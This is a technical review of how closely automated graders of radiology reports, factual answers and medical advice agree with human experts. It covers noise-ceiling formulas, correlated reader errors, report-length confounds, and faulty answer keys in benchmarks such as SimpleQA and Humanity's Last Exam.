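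A grader with the same habit as the readers could still reach 0.94, and would appear better than the grader that was right. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example from medicine, in which a new test detects 80% of cases and the reference test detects only 50%. If the two tests err independently, the new test's measured detection rate is the correct 80%. If they tend to detect the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the measured rate is 96%.

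Comparisons between graders are at risk for the same reason. In simulations from *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference standard strongly distorted the difference in accuracy between two tests only when one test shared the standard's errors and the other did not. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* considers independence a reasonable assumption when a test and its reference standard work by different mechanisms. That assumption is doubtful for a language model and a radiologist comparing the same two texts, since an ambiguous sentence could mislead both.

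A grader can score above the estimated ceiling if it is trained on the same readers who later test it. Part of what the formula treats as random error may be a stable habit that the grader can learn, such as one reader always counting the omission of an old fracture as a mistake. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) found that the usual limit from inter-reader agreement did not apply to a large set of brain-wave recordings, because a single team had labeled them and a model could learn to copy that team's judgment.

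Labels from a program create the same risk. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a classifier's training and test labels came from the same source. An independent labeler disagreed with the test labels on 33 multiple-choice questions, and on 18 of these it chose the option that the researchers had identified as easy to confuse with the label. Random choices among the other options would have produced about nine such cases. A classifier can learn regular mistakes like these more easily than random ones. The simplest precaution is to test a grader against readers whose marks were not used to develop it.

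When one reader is stricter than another by a constant amount, some versions of the intraclass correlation fall but Pearson's *r* does not, so a ceiling for *r* based on those versions would be too low. This matters less when different readers assess different reports, because differences in strictness then add noise to the scores.

A high *r* does not guarantee agreement on the actual scores. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German, warns that a consistently strict automated judge can correlate well with human graders and still disagree with them about who passes. In Uto's approximation, scoring one standard deviation too high lowers an otherwise perfect grader's weighted kappa by a third, so a ceiling of 0.94 falls to about 0.62.

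With yes-or-no labels, the model can fail when readers use different cutoffs. Suppose a lenient reader fails 10% of reports, and a strict reader fails the same ones plus another 20%. They agree on 80% of reports, so the formula gives each reader an accuracy of 89%, which becomes the ceiling for a grader scored against either one. But a grader with the lenient reader's cutoff would match that reader on every report and the strict reader on only 80%. Neither reader has made a random mistake, so we can't tell from the data which cutoff is right.

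A ceiling also depends on which reports are graded. In an example from *Procedures in employment psychology*, an old textbook, ratings with a reliability of 0.50 in one group should have a reliability of 0.87 in a group whose scores are twice as spread out. The ceiling would rise from 0.71 to 0.93 with no change in the raters' skill. The choice of cases can create such a spread, and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cautions that its agreement figures benefit from a sample chosen to cover a wide range of scores.

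Researchers should calculate the ceiling on the same cases, and in the same way, as the grader's score. In one of Cumlin's examples, a program that rates speech quality correlated at 0.87 with listeners' ratings over all recordings but at only 0.62 on clean ones. The ceiling also fell, from 0.95 to 0.82, which explains part of the drop. Researchers also can't use readers' agreement over all 200 ReXVal candidates as the ceiling for a within-study comparison, because that comparison removes the large differences between X-rays.

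Finally, an estimate from few cases can be too high or too low. If a correlation of 0.54 came from two readers and 50 reports, its 95% confidence interval would be about 0.31 to 0.71, and the ceiling against one reader could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.84. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each, but meeting that minimum doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. Rare labels make the estimate even less certain. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three people labeled test questions and agreed unanimously on 84% of them, but kappa was only 0.25 and its confidence interval included zero, so a ceiling based on it would be almost meaningless.

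The grader's score also varies by chance, so even a perfect grader will sometimes score above a correctly calculated ceiling. If a grader keeps scoring above the ceiling on new reports, the more likely explanations are that the ceiling was estimated too low or that the grader has learned the readers' habits.

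## How close do graders of radiology reports come to the limit?

On some tasks, the best graders now agree with a radiologist about as well as a second radiologist does. They are worse at counting all the errors in a report and at detecting omissions. They also fall short of the noise ceiling where it can be estimated. Part of their measured agreement comes from the length of the reports rather than the accuracy.

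### The record on ReXVal

Ostmeier and colleagues compared several graders' scores with the total number of errors that the six ReXVal radiologists counted in the 200 reports. ROUGE, which measures only word overlap, had a tau of 0.56. RadCliQ, the combination of older graders, reached 0.61, and the GREEN score reached 0.63. The margins of error for all three overlap.

GREEN did much better, with a tau of 0.79, when the researchers ignored its scoring formula and just counted the errors the model had listed. RadMatch, which Corbière and colleagues released two years later, also reached 0.79 on ReXVal. Either graders have stopped improving at this task or ReXVal has little room left to show improvement.

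Ostmeier and colleagues compare GREEN's score of 0.63 with the agreement between pairs of radiologists, a tau of 0.48 to 0.64, which they call an "upper bound". This comparison understates how much GREEN could improve, because they scored it against all six radiologists combined, a much steadier target than any one of them. If pairs agree at that level, the limit against the average of six is roughly 0.83 to 0.89, ignoring ties. The GREEN score would then be well below the limit, and the error count, at 0.79, fairly close to it.

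This estimate is uncertain because the range may describe individual categories of error rather than totals, and because the same paper lists the doubtful inter-expert figure of 0.81 without explaining the difference.

The paper also allows a more direct comparison, because it gives the average gap between each pair of raters' counts of significant errors. On average, two radiologists differed by 0.83 errors per report, somewhat less than the 1.02 between a radiologist and GREEN. However, one of the six radiologists was as close to GREEN as to any colleague.

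### Weighting errors by severity

GREEN subtracts as much for a missed nodule as for a missed tension pneumothorax, which can kill within minutes. CRIMSON, which Baharoon and colleagues released in March 2026, gives each abnormal finding one of four weights:

| Weight | Kind of finding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Urgent | Tension pneumothorax |
| 0.5 | Needs action, but not urgently | Nodule or moderate effusion |
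| 0.25 | Worth recording, but needs no action | Extra rib in the neck |
| 0 | Expected or benign | Wear in an older patient's spine |

The weight can depend on the patient. Calcium in the wall of the aorta has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but may count as needing action in a 25-year-old.

A finding with weight *w* that appears in both reports earns a credit of *w* if the candidate describes it correctly. Each significant mistake in the description, such as the wrong side, adds 0.5 to a penalty *e*, and the credit becomes *w* × *w* / (*w* + *e*). The score is then

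(total credit − weight of false findings) / weight of all findings in the reference.

Suppose the reference report describes a tension pneumothorax on the right and a moderate effusion, with a total weight of 1.5. The candidate report puts the pneumothorax on the left, describes the effusion correctly and invents a nodule. The pneumothorax adds 1 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67, the effusion adds 0.5 and the nodule subtracts 0.5, which leaves 0.67. Dividing by the total weight gives a score of 0.67 / 1.5 = 0.44. A separate formula keeps negative scores above −1.

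The example also shows a questionable choice. A report that puts a tension pneumothorax on the wrong side still gets two-thirds of the credit for it, on the reasoning that it at least draws the radiologist's attention to the problem. But that error could lead a clinician to put a needle into the wrong side of the patient's chest.

Baharoon and colleagues compared CRIMSON and GREEN scores with the number of significant errors that the ReXVal radiologists counted, separately for each of the four sets of 50 candidates. The table gives the lowest and highest results.

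| Output | Kendall's tau | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN score | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.79 |
| CRIMSON score | 0.61 to 0.71 | 0.71 to 0.84 |
| GREEN error count | 0.71 to 0.80 | 0.75 to 0.88 |
| CRIMSON error count | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.86 to 0.88 |
| CRIMSON weighted error count | 0.77 to 0.80 | 0.86 to 0.91 |

Both graders do better when they count errors instead of giving a score, and weighting the errors by severity helps a little more. The radiologists also counted errors. A score divides errors by the amount of content, so a long report with four errors can score better than a short one with two. When experts rate overall quality instead, the score agrees with them better than the count does. Bologna and colleagues tested GREEN on RaTE-Eval, a set of reports on nine kinds of scan that experts had rated from 0 to 5. With three language models, GREEN's score had a tau of 0.34 to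 0.43 with the ratings, while its error count had a tau of 0.19 to 0.25.

How close an r of 0.91 is to the ceiling depends on how well two ReXVal readers' totals of significant errors correlate, but Li and colleagues published correlations only for individual categories. If two readers' totals correlated at 0.45, the ceiling against the average of six readers would be 0.91, and CRIMSON's weighted count would have reached it on one set. If they correlated at 0.80, the ceiling would be 0.98.

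Baharoon and colleagues also built two tests. RadJudge has 30 cases in which three chest radiologists agreed on how to rank the candidate reports. CRIMSON ranked all 30 correctly, GREEN 10 and RadCliQ 8. But the ten categories of cases closely follow CRIMSON's design. For example, patient context, the handling of normal findings and partial credit have three cases each. The test shows that CRIMSON does what its developers intended, but not how it handles cases that divide radiologists, since none were included.

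In RadPref, a broader test, three chest radiologists rated two candidate reports for each of 100 reference reports on a scale from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (equivalent to the reference). CRIMSON's scores matched the radiologists' preferences better than any other grader's, and Baharoon and colleagues say that its agreement with the radiologists approached the radiologists' agreement with each other. The candidates ranged from AI drafts to reports picked at random, which makes high agreement easier to reach.

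The radiologists also classified the severity of each error, and CRIMSON assigned the same class 75% to 82% of the time, depending on the radiologist. These percentages cover only errors that both CRIMSON and the radiologist found, so they don't account for errors CRIMSON missed.

CRIMSON beat GREEN on ReXVal, but it ran on GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than the one behind GREEN. When Bologna and colleagues ran both methods on the same three language models to grade other reports, GREEN's score did better every time. On chest X-ray reports from RadEval, GREEN's tau with the radiologists' error counts was 0.29 to 0.33 and CRIMSON's was 0.20 to 0.26. On RaTE-Eval, CRIMSON reached 0.22 to 0.30. CRIMSON's rules were written for chest X-rays, which may explain why it did worse on RaTE-Eval but not why it did worse on RadEval.

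### Graders and readers on the same task

The fairest comparison scores the grader and a second radiologist against the same person's marks. Corbière and colleagues did this with their 300 candidate CT reports. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the highest tau a perfect grader could be expected to reach against one radiologist. The estimate uses the bell-curve formula for tau and ignores ties.

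| Errors counted | Tau between radiologists | Tau between RadMatch and a radiologist | Rough ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Significant errors | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

On significant errors, RadMatch agreed with the radiologists slightly better than they agreed with one another. Agreement among the radiologists was low because they had different thresholds for significance, and a program that consistently applies a threshold in the middle can agree with each of them better than they agree with one another. RadMatch's agreement on significant errors was still below the ceiling. On all errors, where the radiologists agreed more closely, RadMatch was clearly worse than a second radiologist.

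Schwartz and colleagues compared graders with radiologists who judged reports against the image. They took 100 chest X-rays that are not in ReXVal and generated a report for each, half with MAIRA-2 and half with LLaVA-Rad, two public report-writing models. Two radiologists saw each X-ray with the AI report and the original report, unlabeled and in random order, and independently marked the errors in all 200 reports. They were instructed to mark a finding visible on the X-ray but absent from the report as an omission, and a claim that the X-ray did not support as a false finding. They were also told to record a wrong side or severity as an omission and to ignore comparisons with earlier scans.

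The two readers agreed poorly on the total number of errors, with an intraclass correlation of 0.21 for one reader and 0.35 for the average of both. A perfect grader would therefore be expected to correlate at about 0.46 with one reader and 0.59 with the average. These limits may be slightly too low if one reader was consistently stricter than the other.

RadRef, which grades reports from the X-ray without a reference report, judged which of the two reports on each X-ray had fewer omissions. Its tau with the readers' average was 0.295, compared with 0.386 between the readers. The difference could be chance, because with only 100 X-rays the 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.10 to 0.47 for RadRef and 0.20 to 0.55 for the readers). But RadRef was compared with the average of two readers, which is an easier target than one reader's marks, so the real gap between RadRef and a radiologist may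 be larger than 0.09.

This comparison could not include graders such as GREEN, because they use the original report as their reference and would give it a perfect score. Schwartz and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on the 100 AI reports alone, this time between reports on different X-rays. The table shows how often each grader ordered two reports the same way as a given reader. Random guessing would match the reader 50% of the time.

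| | Omissions, Reader 1 | Omissions, Reader 2 | False findings, Reader 1 | False findings, Reader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 63.1% | 49.2% | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| GREEN | 61.0% | 53.4% | 51.6% | 58.7% |
| RadRef | 64.1% | 53.0% | 50.1% | 51.9% |
| BLEU | 63.4% | 53.5% | 47.4% | 62.7% |
| The other reader | 65.6% | 62.7% | 71.0% | 57.5% |

None of the graders in the study predicted either reader's judgments of omissions as well as the other reader did. On false findings, CRIMSON matched each reader about 76% of the time, more often than the readers matched each other (71.0% in one direction and 57.5% in the other).

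Like CRIMSON, BLEU predicted Reader 2's judgments better than Reader 1 did, even though BLEU cannot distinguish true statements from false ones. Something other than skill must therefore be lowering Reader 1's figure, so CRIMSON's higher figure does not show that it judges false findings better than a radiologist.

The treatment of ties explains much of this. The comparison leaves out pairs of reports to which the target reader gave the same count. But if only the other reader gave the two reports the same count, the pair stays in and earns half a point, as a guess would on average. Radiologists who mark few false findings give many reports a count of zero, so they lose many points this way. CRIMSON's score can take many values, so it probably ties less often.

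The two readers' figures show how large the effect is. Agreement equals 50% + (S − O) / 2N, where S is the number of pairs the readers ordered the same way, O is the number they ordered oppositely, and N is the number the target reader separated. S − O is the same whichever reader is the target, so only N can explain why one figure is 21 points above chance and the other 7.5. Reader 2 must have separated about 2.8 times as many pairs as Reader 1, so most of the pairs Reader 2 separated were ties when Reader 1 was the predictor.

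CRIMSON may also have a real advantage. It had a reference report to compare with, while the readers had to interpret the X-ray. Under the ceiling formulas, a grader that makes fewer mistakes than two inconsistent readers can agree with each of them better than they agree with each other. The 76% is consistent with this explanation, but a fair test would give the readers' marks and CRIMSON's scores the same chance to tie.

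### Longer reports have more errors

On ReXVal, report length alone correlates with the radiologists' error counts almost as well as the GREEN score does (tau of 0.55 against 0.63). Part of a grader's measured agreement with radiologists may therefore come from report length.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, which tests a cheap grader based on Jev. Jev is a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Like RadFact, the grader checks each finding in one report against the other report, but it then adds up the probabilities of a discrepancy. As a baseline, the researchers counted the findings in the two reports without checking whether any were correct.

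The reports come from two sets. RadEvalX has 100 AI reports, in which two radiologists identified the errors by consensus. The other set, from RadEval, has 208 reference reports, each with three AI candidates. The table gives the tau between each grader's scores and the total number of errors.

| Method | RadEvalX | RadEval |
|---|---|---|
| Counting findings | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| RadCliQ | 0.38 | 0.14 |
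| GREEN | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Jev | 0.57 | 0.40 |

On the RadEval reports, counting findings did better than GREEN or RadCliQ. Jev beat this baseline on both sets, so it was detecting more than the size of the report. But its score of 0.40 is hard to interpret without knowing that a program with no medical knowledge could reach 0.26.

Comparing only candidate reports for the same X-ray removes much of this effect. When Schwartz and colleagues did this on ReXVal, BLEU ordered 45.1% of pairs correctly, no better than guessing. When they pooled all the X-rays, BLEU rose to 70.7%. Every grader that uses a reference report gained 7.1 to 25.6 percentage points from pooling. RadRef, whose scores are almost unrelated to length, lost 9.3 points.

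The better graders still did well when comparing reports on the same X-ray. Excluding pairs that the grader scored as ties, CRIMSON ordered 76.9% of pairs correctly, GREEN 73.9% and RadRef 73.1%. RadRef gave different scores to only 61.8% of pairs, and counting ties as half correct lowers its result to 64.3%. GREEN's tau was 0.40, compared with 0.63 for the pooled reports, though the pooled figure also included kinds of error that Schwartz and colleagues left out. Readers would also agree less about reports on the same X-ray, so GREEN's lower tau does not mean that it is further from its ceiling.

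Preference tests also compare reports on the same X-ray. When the two radiologists in the study by Ostmeier and colleagues preferred the same report, GREEN scored that report higher 62% of the time (confidence interval 49% to 75%), so it may have done no better than chance.

Pooling reports from different X-rays does not always make a grader look better. Xu and colleagues found that GREEN's tau with significant errors on the RadEval reports was 0.18 when pooled and 0.20 within the same X-ray. CheXbert's pooled scores were slightly higher for reports with more errors, but within the same X-ray it was one of the two best graders at tracking omissions, with a tau of 0.50.

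The right comparison depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants to find the AI drafts most in need of checking can use length as a clue, because longer drafts do contain more errors. A developer choosing between two AI models needs to know which one wrote the better report on the same patient, and length is mostly a distraction there. The choice of comparison can change which grader looks best. On a sample of 200 RadEval pairs, Huang and colleagues found that RadMatch had a higher pooled tau than Jev (0.45 against 0.32). When reports on the same X-ray were compared, Jev scored higher on a similar measure (0.25 against 0.04), but the sample had only 69 such comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

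Graders that agree with radiologists to a similar degree can also differ on whether a report is better than a blank one. On ReXVal, GREEN and CRIMSON differ by only three percentage points in their agreement with radiologists. Schwartz and colleagues used both to score a blank report and MAIRA-2's report for each of 150 X-rays. The blank report scored higher in 11% of cases with GREEN and 55% with CRIMSON, counting ties as half. Both graders give a blank report 0 when the patient has an abnormality that matters. That is GREEN's lowest possible score, but CRIMSON scores a report below 0 if its false findings outweigh its correct ones.

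### Which errors graders judge badly

Graders are very good at recognizing a single changed statement. Huang and colleagues used a longer set of questions to test Jev on individual sentences, some with planted errors. It distinguished sentences with a reversed finding, such as "no effusion" for "effusion", from unchanged ones with an AUC of 0.98, and did equally well on changed locations and severities. Whole reports are harder to grade because a grader must also notice what is missing, avoid counting one error twice and decide which errors matter.

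Automated graders are worse at detecting omissions than false findings. Bologna and colleagues had a language model introduce one, two or three errors into each of a set of correct reports, then used GREEN and their own grader, VERT, to count them. VERT uses a prompt similar to GREEN's but has the model give an overall score directly. The graders' counts correlated well with the number of invented findings (tau of 0.87 to 0.91) but less well with the number of omissions (0.74 to 0.75). They usually undercounted when a report had more than one omission. On ReXVal, Schwartz and colleagues found that RadFact ordered 77% of pairs correctly by false findings but only 56% by omissions, which was not significantly better than chance.

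Xu and colleagues' results on RadEval seem to contradict this. Among reports on the same X-ray, several graders' overall scores tracked the number of omissions, but none significantly tracked the number of false findings, wrong locations or wrong severities. However, an overall score depends on all of a report's errors, so it can be a poor guide to one kind even if the grader recognizes every example. Bologna and colleagues instead compared the graders' own counts of each kind of error with radiologists' counts on RadEval reports. Tau was 0.52 to 0.59 for false findings and omissions, and 0.26 to 0.47 for the rarer kinds, such as wrong locations and severities. Radiologists also agree less about the rarer kinds, at least on ReXVal, so the lower figures do not prove that graders judge them worse than radiologists do.

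Most of the graders that Bologna and colleagues tested also counted more errors than the radiologists did in reports where the radiologists had marked fewer than six, and fewer errors than the radiologists did where they had marked more. Even a perfect grader would show some of this pattern, because radiologists tend to have overcounted in the reports with the highest human counts and missed errors in the reports with the lowest.

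Language models often mark harmless differences as errors. *Beyond Scalar Scores* tested eight of them on 400 pairs of reports from ReEvalMed, half with a clinically significant error and half with only a harmless change. GPT-5.1 flagged 98.5% of the significant errors but correctly labeled only 42.5% of the harmless changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 91.5% of the errors and correctly labeled 84.0% of the harmless changes. CRIMSON's figures were 75.0% and 80.5%, at the cutoff that best balanced the two.

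Asking the models to find the differences first and judge their significance separately did not reliably solve the problem. It raised GPT-5.1's figure for harmless changes to 69.5% but lowered Claude's to 51.0%. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may be better at telling harmless changes from significant ones. If a grader counts errors, each harmless change it misclassifies as significant adds as much to the total as a real mistake.

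Training a grader on experts' ratings can bring it closer to those experts without making it better in general. Bologna and colleagues trained a mid-sized open model on about 1,500 rated reports from RaTE-Eval. Its tau was 0.58 on other RaTE-Eval reports, higher than that of any model they prompted but did not train, and 0.19 on RadEval. The model may have learned the habits of one group of raters, or it may have done worse on RadEval because that dataset records error counts instead of quality scores.

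Some graders also give different scores when they grade the same reports again. Huang and colleagues ran RadMatch five times on the same 50 pairs of reports. They used a smaller language model than RadMatch's developers had, with its default settings, which add some randomness to each answer. Only 10% of the pairs got the same score every time, and the tau between the rankings from two runs was typically only 0.66. Turning off the randomness raised the tau between runs to 0.97. It also raised the average tau with the radiologists from 0.40 to 0.47, so some of RadMatch's apparent disagreement with them came from this randomness.

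## Is the limit the same for medical answers and general questions of fact?

The ceiling formulas apply to text on any subject, but the limit is often higher when nobody has to interpret an image. On short questions of fact, the limit depends mainly on how many entries in the answer key are wrong or ambiguous. People disagree more when they judge whether a longer answer is complete or whether medical advice is good.

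### Short questions with one answer

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. One person wrote each question and its answer, a second person answered it independently, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched. A language model then compares an AI model's answers with the agreed ones and marks each as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

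The researchers then had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. The grader marked 944 of these answers correct. The researchers read the other 56 and found that 15 were in fact correct and 13 were the third person's mistakes, such as giving only a year when the question also asked for the month. The remaining 28 exposed faults in the questions or the answer key, so Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. One kind of fault was asking for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. In another case, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

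A model that answered every question correctly would therefore score about 97%, or slightly more if it sometimes happened to match the key on ambiguous answers. This limit is much higher than in most of the radiology studies.

The grader wrongly rejected 15 of the third person's 959 correct answers, or 1.6%. Errors at that rate hardly affect the score of a weak model. GPT-4o got 38% of the questions right, so only about 1% of its "incorrect" marks would be mistakes. In a separate check, the researchers read 300 graded answers and likewise disagreed with the grader on only two. But the third person was right so often that 27% of the answers the grader rejected were correct. As AI models improve, a larger share of their rejected answers will also be correct.

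The 3% applies only to questions that passed the selection process. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean set of the same kind, started with 1,501 questions. Annotators from different crowdsourcing platforms agreed on 77% of them, and experts then rejected 19% of those, which left about 940. High agreement on short facts is therefore partly due to selection, as it was when radiology researchers dropped the cases on which their two readers disagreed.

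Careful selection can also keep errors low for longer answers. *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts, reports that only 1.7% of its questions have errors, mostly caused by ambiguous wording.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. Of the 1,218 left after removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics, they dropped 145 (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. This is about four times the rate that Wei and colleagues estimated. One likely reason is that, when choosing among similar questions, Haas and colleagues had favored those that three leading AI models all got wrong. A model is usually marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, so choosing questions that models miss also brings in faulty ones.

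Some of the limit came from the grading rules. The original grader required numbers to match the key to the last significant figure. One model's answer for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 was 2,111,532, and it was marked wrong because the answer in the key was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues gave each numerical answer an acceptable range, usually 1% or 5% either way for larger numbers. This change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4. The researchers had to decide how much error to allow even though nobody disputed the facts, much as radiologists have to decide which errors matter.

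### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Expert questions are harder to check. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of question writers (2026) describe Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The organizers accepted a question only if leading AI models failed to answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which went to expert reviewers. The reviewers did not have to verify a full solution if it would take more than five minutes.

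This process can greatly increase the share of wrong answers in the key. Suppose question writers got the answer wrong in 3% of the 70,000 attempts, a figure invented for illustration. AI models would rarely give the same wrong answer, so nearly all of those 2,100 questions would pass, and they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, used experts and its own software to check the chemistry and biology questions. It found that about 29% of the answers conflicted with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One of the disputes is mostly about what the question means. The question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the official answer was oganesson, a synthetic element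 of which scientists have made only a handful of atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may not be chemically "noble", and does not appear in published accounts of the gases on Earth.

In Scale AI's own later review of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disputed about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The rule for combining opinions therefore explains part of the gap between the two reviews, just as it changed how many X-rays a panel of radiologists labeled abnormal.

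In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed the remaining 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score. The table gives four models' accuracy on the text-only questions, and separately on those where the revision changed the question or the answer.

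| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

For most of the models, the gain on all questions is about 26% of the gain on the changed ones, which implies that roughly one question in four had a fault that could affect the score. The corrections left these four models in the same order but narrowed some of the gaps. For example, Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 percentage points to 4.9.

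The corrected scores may be too high. GPT-5.2 got 52.5% of the changed questions right after correction, but only about 40% of the unchanged ones, judging from the table. Many of the faulty questions may have been easy, and passed the original test only because the models' correct answers did not match the key. But Zhai and colleagues also used AI models to flag suspicious answers and suggest repairs. Although experts made the final decisions, the models' suggestions may have influenced them, which would be another case of incorporation bias.

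Reviewers could settle a larger share of disputes in math than in engineering or the humanities. Among the math questions that failed the first check, they judged 60% of the answers right and 37% wrong, leaving very few undecided. In engineering and the humanities, they could not decide on roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers. No corrected version settles the whole exam. FutureHouse has published a smaller set of checked chemistry and biology questions, and 28% of the questions in the version by Zhai and colleagues still have no confirmed answer.

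### Claims checked against a text

Researchers can give people and graders the same document, rather than a short answer key, and ask whether it supports a claim. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) did this with hospital records. Clinicians and a grader built on a language model checked 13,290 statements about 100 patients against the patients' notes. Clinicians agreed with each other at most 88.5% of the time. The grader agreed with the clinicians' combined and adjudicated labels up to 92.7% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that it was better than the average clinician.

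However, combined labels are easier to match than one clinician's. If the labels are yes or no and the clinicians make independent mistakes, agreement of 88.5% means that each clinician is right about 94% of the time and a majority of three is right about 99% of the time. Another equally good clinician would match that majority on about 93% of statements, almost exactly as often as the grader did. This suggests that the grader is about as good as a clinician and roughly six points below the ceiling of about 99%.

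*MedVAL-Bench* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of medical writing. Twelve physicians checked 840 AI-written texts, including Spanish translations of hospital summaries, notes of conversations between doctors and patients, and the impressions of radiology reports. They compared each text with the AI's input, listed the clinically significant errors and assigned the text one of four risk levels. In one example, the input rules out a pleural effusion but the AI reports a small one, an error rated Level 4, the most serious level.

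The dataset has only one risk level for each text, which is not enough to measure how often two physicians would agree or to calculate a noise ceiling. Physicians would probably agree less often on the risk level than on whether an error exists. The first two levels differ only in whether expert review is "not required" or "optional", and physicians could easily disagree about which applies. For the 135 answers to questions about medication, the input was only the patient's question, so the physicians had to rely on their own knowledge and could disagree about the medicine as well as the text.

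The best evidence on general questions comes from *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), which tested 54 language models as graders of 1,994 AI answers on subjects such as technical support and company documents. Three trained annotators also compared each answer with a reference answer and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1. The average kappa between annotators was 0.80, and the best model had an average kappa of 0.81 with them. Annotators had to score at least 80% accuracy in a trial and took part in weekly evaluation sessions, which probably helped them agree.

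Han and colleagues also tested whether a grader could pass for one of the annotators. They calculated

z = (grader's average kappa with the annotators − average kappa between annotators) / standard deviation of the kappas between annotators.

Of the graders whose scores correlated at 0.80 or more with the annotators' average, 23 were classed as "human-like" (z between −1 and 1) and four as "super-consistent" (z above 1).

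These categories are less precise than they look. Three annotators form only three pairs, so the standard deviation comes from three numbers. The published z-scores also imply an average kappa between annotators of about 0.78, not the reported 0.80, and using the lower figure would move some graders into a different category.

Han and colleagues leave open whether the super-consistent graders are more reliable than people or miss subtleties that people notice. Krippendorff's alpha among the annotators was 0.79. If we use that as the reliability of one annotator, we would expect another annotator to correlate at about 0.85 with the average of the three, and a perfect grader at about 0.96. The best grader reached 0.88, so it may make slightly fewer mistakes than a typical annotator, though it could also share some of the annotators' habits. As in ReXVal, the comparison would not reveal a wrong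 reference answer.

Existing labels can also make a grader look worse than it is. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a grader for long AI-written research reports. On Factcheck-Bench, a public set of labeled claims, the grader's verdicts differed from 36 of 200 labels. The researchers reviewed those 36 cases and attributed 32 to the labels, because the claim was ambiguous or the evidence supported the grader's verdict. If the grader was right in all 32, its accuracy would be 98% rather than the measured 82%.

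That is an optimistic estimate. The researchers were checking their own grader, and a truly ambiguous claim has no right answer. They also reviewed only the cases where the grader and the label disagreed. This kind of review can raise a grader's measured accuracy but not lower it, because it misses cases where the grader and the label were both wrong.

### Medical advice and conversation

Good medical advice is harder to define than a correct date. For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora and colleagues at OpenAI collected 5,000 health conversations and had 262 physicians write criteria for good responses, such as telling the user to seek emergency care. They then compared GPT-4.1's grading with physicians' grading on criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.71, a measure that gives equal weight to criteria that were met and those that were not. Guessing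 would score about 0.5. In five of seven areas, GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' judgments better than the average physician did.

A written criterion specifies in advance what a response should contain, which removes one source of disagreement, but physicians can still disagree about whether a vague sentence meets it. For example, one physician might count "see a doctor soon if it gets worse" as a warning to seek urgent care, and another might not. A grader that outperforms the average physician is not necessarily close to the limit.

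*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) shows how a grader's agreement with people changes as people agree less with one another. Its dataset, UPHELD, has about 30,700 AI-written replies in everyday conversations, such as a customer choosing a car. Five people compared each reply with one by a professional writer and rated whether the two had the same content and style, so the study is only indirectly about factual accuracy. The average kappa between raters was 0.33.

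The next table groups the replies by how many of the five raters chose the most common rating. It shows how often individual raters matched that rating, and how often a language model did when using either a five-point scale or a yes-or-no answer.

| Raters who agreed | Individual raters | Grader, five-point scale | Grader, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 47% | 34% | 76% |
| Three or four of five | 69% | 38% | 80% |
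| All five | 100% | 63% | 93% |

The grader's scores matched human ratings least where the raters agreed least with one another. Noise in the ratings is only part of the reason, because the replies that raters agreed on most often were also the easiest to grade. These were random replies and close paraphrases of the writer's text. Even ROUGE, which only compares words, had a correlation of 0.68 with the content ratings when all five raters agreed, compared with 0.33 overall.

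Human disagreement also cannot explain all of the grader's mistakes, because the grader failed to match 37% of the unanimous human ratings on the five-point scale. Removing the disputed cases would raise its score but would not make it a good grader.

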